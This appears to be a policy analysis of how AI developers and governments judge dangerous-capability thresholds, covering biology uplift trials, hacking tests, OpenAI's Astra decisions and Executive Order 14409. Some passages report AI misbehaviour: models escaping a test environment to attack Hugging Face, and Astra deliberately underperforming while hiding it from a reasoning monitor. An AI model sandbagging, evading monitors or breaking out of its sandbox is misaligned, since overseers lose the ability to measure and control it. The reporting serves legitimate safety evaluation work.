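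No model could have reached either upper limit in this trial, however dangerous it was, unless scores could exceed 100%. One limit was five times the control score of 25%, which is 125%, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The alternative, a raw gain of 0.8 over the control score, would require 105%. Ho and Berg also complain that Anthropic did not explain where its limits came from, though they think the company was largely right to take precautions.

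It is also unclear how much a score of 63% means, because every participant in the trial made at least one critical error. If Deloitte had counted only plans without such errors, every group would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift. Whether partial credit makes sense depends largely on whether one thinks an attacker would find and correct the remaining mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill, but to be conservative, it kept a similar limit for them.

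### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested practical skill directly. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing their samples did not know who had used AI.

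The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Whether this result would clear the models depends on how the limit is worded. The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 points by Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions. A regulator could have declared the models below a limit of 10 extra percentage points of successful novices, but not below a limit of a doubled success rate, because the interval for the ratio extends past 2. When hardly anyone succeeds without AI, a few extra successes make a large ratio but a small difference. The difference is closer to what matters for public safety, since it determines how many more people could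 carry out an attack.

Hong and colleagues also found signs of modest help. People with AI were more likely to succeed at growing human cells (69%, against 55% of those without it), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the tasks at 21 of 22 recorded steps. After the data were in, the researchers chose to pool all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

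The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect on the main outcome. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues also overestimated how many would finish. Their median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off.

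### Two trials and two bottlenecks

Novices gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

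This interval doesn't overlap with the one for the laboratory trial's main outcome, but the two results are compatible because they concern different steps. Which result someone gives more weight will depend on whether they think the main obstacle to making a weapon is knowing what to do, as in Zhang's result, or doing the work by hand, as in the laboratory trial. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists don't seem to rank it well above other obstacles. Anthropic was unsure how much manual skill mattered.

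The laboratory trial also showed how easily experts can misjudge a bottleneck. They expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was harder than expected, and the models often made it harder still by giving wrong sequences and reagents.

Neither trial covered every step in making a weapon. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and supplies, and the participants practised the steps separately without combining them into one project. These conditions would make it easier to succeed in the trial than in a real attack. Other conditions could make it harder. Participants had only four hours of training in AI use, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In Zhang's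 study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices could have used the models more effectively.

Every biology test has a gap of this kind, and *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that the gap makes it harder to declare that a model has crossed a threshold than to declare that it has not. A developer needs evidence covering nearly the whole process to declare a crossing, but can rule one out by pointing to some part of the process at which the model fails. The strength of that evidence depends on the assumption that an attacker could not get past that part in another way.

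### Results that arrive late

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead it. A developer usually has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, so an eight-week trial can rarely inform the decision whether to release the model it tests.

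Expense is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR compares this with about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether faster tests still predict what people can do, and using the faster tests for each model release in between.

This would work only if developers can correct a mistake. If a trial shows six months later that a model needed stronger safeguards, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add them, but one that has published the weights cannot take back the copies. The same delay in evidence could therefore be acceptable for one release but not for another, even if the two models had identical abilities.

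### Which baseline

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps novices. The company compares that help with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the year chosen as the baseline. In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices complete a procedure with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best AI already on sale, and 17% with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by 12 percentage points over the 2021 tools, more than tripling it, but by only 2 points over the best AI already on sale. If the threshold is a 10-point increase, the model crosses it on the first baseline but not on the second.

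A fixed baseline shows how much danger AI as a whole has added, while a moving baseline shows how much this particular release would add. The fixed baseline also prevents the tolerated level of danger from rising with each release. But once a capability is common, every competent new model crosses the fixed threshold, including models that give attackers nothing new. OpenAI deals with this problem separately. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer, and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

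Testers cannot reproduce a past year exactly. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of for their control group, including AI summaries in search engines, but the group could still watch videos made after 2021. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Anthropic argues for comparing AI with the most accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. But the threshold it was assessing for Opus 4 refers to the tools of 2023, which included GPT-4. If GPT-4 would have helped the control group, the 2.53× figure overstates uplift by the threshold's standard.

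### Which attacker

Changing the assumed attacker can also reverse the finding. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. It described the second finding as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

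Trials with novices provide little evidence about trained biologists. A lack of manual skills held back the participants in the laboratory trial, but a trained biologist already has those skills and might need help only with a design or an unfamiliar technique. In Righetti's baseline, a fifth of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus, compared with 1% of science graduates, and those who could are ten times as likely to try. There is now some evidence of misuse by trained people. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a September 2026 report from the company with case studies of scientific researchers misusing its models.

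Trials with experts are possible, and Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included uplift trials on a virology protocol and a catastrophic scenario. But METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and work on an established procedure is easier to grade than a new design that nobody should build.

### Whether hacking is different

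These difficulties might be specific to biology. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a government can test hacking ability objectively, because a model either exploits an existing software flaw or doesn't. The article presents this as the kind of criterion that can support a legal threshold, and as far less contested than whether a model could help build a biological weapon. The article comments on the executive order under which the National Security Agency is to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities.

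The argument holds for a single exploit. When a model writes an attack that takes control of a program, a second laboratory can run the same code and see whether it works. Nobody has to recruit participants, estimate what they would have done without help, or award partial credit. Testers can also compare their results with a long record of real cyberattacks, whereas biological attacks have been very rare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recounts two cyberattacks that Anthropic's investigators described in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

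Even so, the test is conclusive only when the model produces a working exploit. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, attempts and computing budget it had, and more of each can change the result greatly. For a given piece of software, it is therefore easier to argue that a model has crossed the threshold than that it has not, whereas in biology it is easier to argue that it has not.

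A threshold also has to cover more than one exploit. Suppose a model can attack 30 of 100 flaws in neglected software and 2 of 100 in fully updated browsers. All 200 results are facts that any laboratory could confirm. The model has crossed the threshold if it is set at one working exploit against an updated browser, but not if it is set at half of either group. If the wording is "many" systems, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold, the 200 results do not determine whether the model has crossed it.

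The developers' own wordings, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* collected them, differ on most of these points.

| Developer | Attacker | Target | Time or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened" systems, or flaws of operational use | Not specified |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level knowledge | New, high-value flaws | Not specified |
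| Microsoft (High) | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Not specified |
| Meta (corporate networks) | Not specified | A fully updated company network with strong login protection | Well below black-market prices, or a short time |
| Magic (one of several) | Talented computer science undergraduate | Critical infrastructure | Three months and $1 million of computing |

Magic's wording is unusually exact about the budget, but it requires only a "substantial chance" of success. Two testers who both measured a 20% chance could still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

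The single-exploit test leaves out defenders. One of Meta's thresholds requires a model to find and exploit flaws before defenders can find and fix them. Whether a model meets it depends on how quickly software companies release fixes, which could improve while the model stays the same. Attackers also have to avoid being noticed. AISI's simulated attack on a company takes 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each step, an intruder would finish undetected 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power). A test without defenders would still count every completed attack as a success.

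A completed attack is still far from severe harm in OpenAI's sense, such as thousands of deaths. A single exploit against one browser could cause such harm only if someone used it on many machines, or on a few very important ones, and the victims could not recover quickly. The step from attack to severe harm therefore rests on assumptions about attackers and defenders, as it does in biology.

### What would have to be written down

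For Just Security's argument to succeed, a regulator would have to settle the following before anyone tested the model:

- the population of software from which testers draw the targets, with versions and settings, and a rule for replacing flaws once they become public
- what counts as a successful attack, and how much a human may help
- the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget
- whether the targets have active defenders, and what those defenders can see and do
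- how many successes amount to a crossing, and how sure the testers must be
- which attacker all of this represents, and why success at this level would make severe harm more likely

With the first five, any competent tester could apply the threshold and others could check the verdict. The sixth justifies the other five. Testing more models would not supply that justification, and a regulator that left it out would have a reproducible threshold with no stated connection to danger.

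The same can be done for biology. One of Righetti's capability thresholds is met if, in a trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who complete a laboratory procedure within three months. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and fixed exact pass marks, such as the proportion of cells that had to be alive, though they had to revise some of these during the trial. A verdict under rules like these would be no less objective than one about exploits, but it would take much longer. The executive order that Just Security discusses allows 30 days for government review before release, enough for a large set of hacking tests but only about half the length of Hong and colleagues' trial.

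## How developers have decided in practice

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained some rules that an outsider could have applied. It defined early signs of dangerous autonomy as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. It also required a safety margin large enough that a model trained with six times as much effective computing power would still be below the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic described how this had worked in its policy's public log (Anthropic, 2023). Testers had replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others they considered better. In one domain, they had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold margin, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe,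 and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

The second version of the policy, published that month, relied less on scores and more on a written report in which staff argued that a model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. If they wanted to release the model, they first shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. If staff could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The 2025 versions kept this procedure. Like the strict rule for 40 hacking tasks, it places the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, but nobody specified how strong the case had to be.

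### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic for the first time released a model with added protections because, it said, it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. The model was Claude Opus 4, and the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections, called "ASL-3", include filters against help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

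In the planning trial described earlier, Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8×, so comparing the two numbers alone would have cleared the model. Anthropic did not clear it, though it did clear the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose uplift was 1.70×. Unless other tests made the difference, Anthropic's working cut-off therefore seems to have been between 1.70× and 2.53×. Anthropic never gave a figure for that cut-off or a probability that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold.

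### Sixteen employees and a doubled pace

Anthropic handled doubt differently when the threshold concerned AI research. Under its 2025 policy, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

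One of those assessments was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic ran it because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its automated tests, so those tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. None of the employees thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

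Employees know the job better than any outside tester, but a range that wide suggests they were not all estimating the same thing. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The 16 employees also worked for a company that would have had to do more if they had answered yes.

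If Anthropic had declared that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, the policy would have required it to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic didn't declare a crossing, but it did much of what the policy would have required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The same kind of doubt about Opus 4 had led Anthropic to treat that model as having crossed a capability threshold.

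Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, it wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A model that solves 18 of 40 tasks is in a similar position, both "not cleared" and "not shown to have crossed". Testing on more tasks would eventually settle that case but not Anthropic's, where the doubt is about what passing the quick tests implies about real attacks.

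The new policy also reworded the threshold for AI research, which a model would now cross if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It was unclear whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the second.

The two readings could lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that, with a fixed supply of chips, progress rises with the square root of research effort. If AI doubled every researcher's productivity, progress would speed up by only 41%, and doubling the pace would require quadrupling productivity. The median answer in the February survey, a gain of 100%, would exactly meet the threshold on the first reading but fall well short of it on the second.

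Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic's policy page shows that version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July, was the fifth in under five months.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

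A few days later, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold, though not with any particular model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two of the company's documents. In the system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing dated 10 November for its planned share sale, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

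The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the second is a forecast, which no test of Mythos 5.2 could confirm or refute. A forecast may suit a threshold meant to give early warning, since a company that waits until its research has doubled in speed has less time to prepare. Under the 2023 policy, by contrast, a 50% score on listed tasks would have been enough.

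### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework also leaves the decision to people, but it sets indicative thresholds for scores on the automated tests. If a model's scores stay below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude on that basis alone that the model has not crossed the capability threshold. Scores above them do not oblige the group to find that it has.

The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions and can do so without the group. A board committee reviews these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

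OpenAI's first findings at the High level were precautionary. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. By December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach High in hacking. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in hacking, also as a precaution.

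Shortly before the Astra decision, there was a dispute over who was doing this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for hacking, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

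### Astra, from 6 August to 3 September

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It announced the next day that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, but called the evaluations preliminary and gave no scores. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

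At that point the framework's entry for Critical required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the strictest security rules while many other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI said its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

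It is hard to tell how much of this came from the finding, because OpenAI gave both the Astra finding and a July incident as reasons for slowing down. In that incident, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterward. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August.

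On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It had gathered more evidence since its first announcement on 7 August, but it did not say which results it already had at that time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives the details.

The perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a newer flaw in the same software and used that instead. Astra solved 10 of 22 new challenges based almost entirely on unknown flaws, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one.

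OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

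Any competent laboratory with the code could check whether these attacks work. But the threshold requires working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert-led tests covered only two, a leading browser and an operating system. One can reasonably infer that a model that can break both can break many others, but that is still an inference, and OpenAI had not said beforehand how many systems would count as "many". Its written account of the hacking tests does not compare any score with an indicative threshold, although its account of the biology tests does so repeatedly.

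An outside test by the security-testing company Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with Sol's 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's results do not refute OpenAI's finding. A model able to solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time, and Irregular may have used less computing power. But someone with only Irregular's results might well have kept the conclusion "cannot rule out".

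OpenAI never gave a probability for its conclusion. On 7 August it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the ability, on 18 August that Astra "may" have it, on 1 September that it "now believe[s]" Astra has it, and on 3 September that it had "determined" this. OpenAI did not say in the announcements who reached the conclusion. In the system card, it names the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership only in connection with the later question of whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

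### Astra's other verdicts

OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology, and for biology it published its pass marks. Three are the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. The pass mark for the tacit-knowledge test is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra refuses some questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI also reports what it would have scored if every refusal counted as correct.

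| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold. It includes the tacit-knowledge test only because its method of scoring refusals raised the result from 38 correct answers to 54. This method is cautious because a model with its refusals removed might answer correctly, but nobody knows how many answers it would get right. On the published-protocols test, the score of 45.4% is below the threshold of 54%, but with only 108 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55% and includes the threshold.

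OpenAI does not state how many of the four tests a model must pass, and it thinks two of them may have become too easy to be useful. It decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and concluded that laboratory trials might eventually change that decision.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changing one building block of a human protein affects its function. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This conclusion depended on thresholds based on expert opinion. OpenAI set three of them with the help of internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that each of the three was difficult to choose. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

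OpenAI also found that Astra was below High for AI self-improvement. A model meets that threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold, on a test made from 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix.

These two clearances assume that Astra was trying to do well. OpenAI told Astra to fail some questions on purpose and to hide this from an automated monitor that read its reasoning. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It reports no case of Astra doing this without being told to. This doubt doesn't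 affect the hacking verdict, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

### Google and Meta

Google's preset alert thresholds are meant to start an inquiry. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first level of hacking ability. Google's staff still had to decide what the result meant. They judged that the model had not reached the level itself, and Google said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

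Meta relies on numbers least. Under its 2025 framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it uses "expert deliberation" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because it considers no fixed set of metrics enough. Like Google, Meta attributes this to the state of the science. Its most serious threshold concerns a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the experts have to consider every other way an attacker might succeed.

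### How often a preset number settled the matter

The main cases can be set side by side.

| Finding | Date | Verdict | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | May 2025 | Not ruled out | Judgment that 2.53× was too close to 2.8× |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hacking | 2025 | Not crossed | Judgment, after the model passed an alert threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | July 2025 | Treated as crossed | Precaution |
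| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | February 2026 | Not crossed | Judgment, including a staff survey |
| Astra, Critical in hacking | 7 August 2026 | Not ruled out | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
| Astra, Critical in hacking | 1 September 2026 | Crossed | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks |
| Astra, High in biology | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Three of four tests above preset marks, plus precaution |
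| Astra, Critical in biology | September 2026 | Not crossed | All four tests below preset marks |
| Astra, High in self-improvement | September 2026 | Not crossed | Judgment on five tests, with one score reported as below its mark |
| Anthropic's research as a whole | November 2026 | Crossed | Forecast |

Preset numbers clearly settled one of the ten decisions, Astra's clearance at the Critical level in biology, and contributed to several others. Neither of the two outright findings that a model had crossed a threshold came from a preset number.

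The table overstates the role of judgment in one respect, because it covers the hard cases and omits the many weaker models that developers cleared without controversy. Those models scored far below any plausible cut-off.

But developers wrote the thresholds for the hard cases, and a preset pass mark is most likely to be missing when a model is close to the threshold. A company chooses the pass mark when it designs a test, usually for models weaker than the one that will eventually matter. As models approach the threshold, they reach the maximum score, and the company retires the test along with its pass mark. OpenAI had retired the tests it used for High hacking ability by the time it assessed Astra, and Anthropic's automated tests of research ability stopped being informative at about the time it needed them.

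### The case for precaution

Developers defend cannot-rule-out findings as the right response to weak tests. If testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and wrongly clearing it could be far worse than a false alarm, treating it as having crossed has the lower expected harm. Anthropic also argued for Opus 4 that using stronger protections early would let it improve them before it was sure it needed them. The decision was provisional, and the company could have relaxed the protections if better evidence had shown that the model was below the threshold.

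This is a good argument when the protections impose little burden. Filters on questions about viruses inconvenience some biologists, and better security would be worth having in any case. The argument supports taking precautions without establishing that the model crossed the threshold. The later laboratory trial with novices found no significant effect on the core tasks, but Anthropic did not have that result in May 2025, so it does not make the precaution a mistake.

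Developers find precaution harder to apply when a crossing would have larger consequences for them. Read literally, OpenAI's entry for Critical would have required the company to stop all work on its most important model if the model might have crossed the threshold. OpenAI chose something milder, and Anthropic declared Opus 4.6 below its threshold despite having doubts. Both choices may have been sensible, but they suggest that the evidence a developer requires for a crossing depends partly on how serious the consequences would be for that developer. One would expect this of a decision about acceptable risk, but not of a measurement.

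A company that treats every new model as High also stops using the threshold to tell models apart, so its decisions depend on whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic noticed another drawback. Being unable to show that a model was safe justified stronger protections within the company, but it did not convince outsiders that the danger was real, so Anthropic had only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

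### What the companies do not publish

All of these findings come from companies with a stake in the result. Their most obvious incentive is to clear a model, because finding that it crossed a threshold delays sales and adds expense. OpenAI accepted a delay of several weeks with Astra, which suggests that it doesn't always find what is convenient. But a finding of Critical ability is also a sign to customers and investors that a model is exceptionally powerful, so accepting a delay doesn't prove that a company was impartial.

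Companies also choose which decisions to report. Under its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for major deployments but may summarise or redact them. A model that a company uses only internally may never appear in the record, though the early announcement about Astra was an exception. Outsiders rarely learn which tests a company ran but did not report, whether its advisers disagreed, or whether it set the pass mark before seeing the scores. A false clearance might become known only if someone misused the model and investigators traced the harm to it.

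Outside review can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. With access to non-public information, METR came to a less reassuring view of the July models than the public record alone could have justified.

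## How governments have made the decision, and how laws word it

METR could check Anthropic's verdict on its July models because Anthropic showed it a private version of the risk report. Anyone checking a government's verdict has to begin with the legal texts. Some of their words, such as "assess", "benchmark" and "measurable", describe a test, while others, such as "should", "appropriate" and "unacceptable", leave a choice to whoever applies them.

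### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. They were also to use it to "determine the threshold" above which a model "should be designated" a covered frontier model. The designation does not depend on capabilities in biology or other domains.

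"Benchmarking" and "assess" describe a test, but "should be designated" describes a choice, because no benchmark can show what score warrants the government's interest. "Determine" can mean either finding something out, as when a chemist determines a melting point, or deciding it, as when a judge determines a sentence.

The next sentence of the order gives "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, but doesn't need their agreement. The order doesn't make quite clear what the director determines. The previous sentence refers to determining a threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and the order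 assigns no one to decide which models cross it. Section 3(b) lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an official.

Most commentators assume that the director both sets the standard and applies it. On that assumption, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving one official both jobs with no outsider in a position to catch errors, and proposes independent assessors.

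The rest of the procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model before the public does. An earlier draft had 90 days, and Trump called off its signing because he disliked parts of it. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply without delaying releases. The time available for testing therefore depends partly on companies' release schedules, not only on how long a good test takes.

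A developer can stay out of this arrangement, but it can't stop the NSA from assessing its model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X that developers can decline the program but not the label. The developer might not learn its score, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate". Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thought the NSA had used a poor test harness or misread a result couldn't sue under the order.

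### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order left officials to work out the voluntary arrangement with industry. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The next day, the White House went through it with invited companies. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

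The order requires only part of this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to release it, so the White House itself chose to withhold the framework.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. People who described it to Axios said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). One person familiar with the process told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Companies could not photograph the text at the August meeting and have had to work from memory.

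If the leaks are accurate, each part of the definition tests something different. Anyone can check whether a model is closed-source, but this doesn't measure how well it can hack. If an open model and a closed one could break into the same browser equally fast, only the closed one would qualify. "State-of-the-art" compares a model with its rivals, so a model could stop qualifying because a competitor released a better one. Whether a model poses a national security risk depends on a threat model that the government has not published. It is also not known how this definition relates to the NSA's classified threshold, or whether a model has to meet one or both.

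The framework also seems to spread the decision more widely than the order does. Axios' sources said that various administration officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. The NSA still expects a large part in it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director said in late August that it wanted access to "all" models. The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

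Outsiders can read the order and notice when a company postpones a launch, but they can't see the tasks, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the pass mark, the margin for error or which models the NSA has designated. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order also doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts and independent experts can eventually examine the records.

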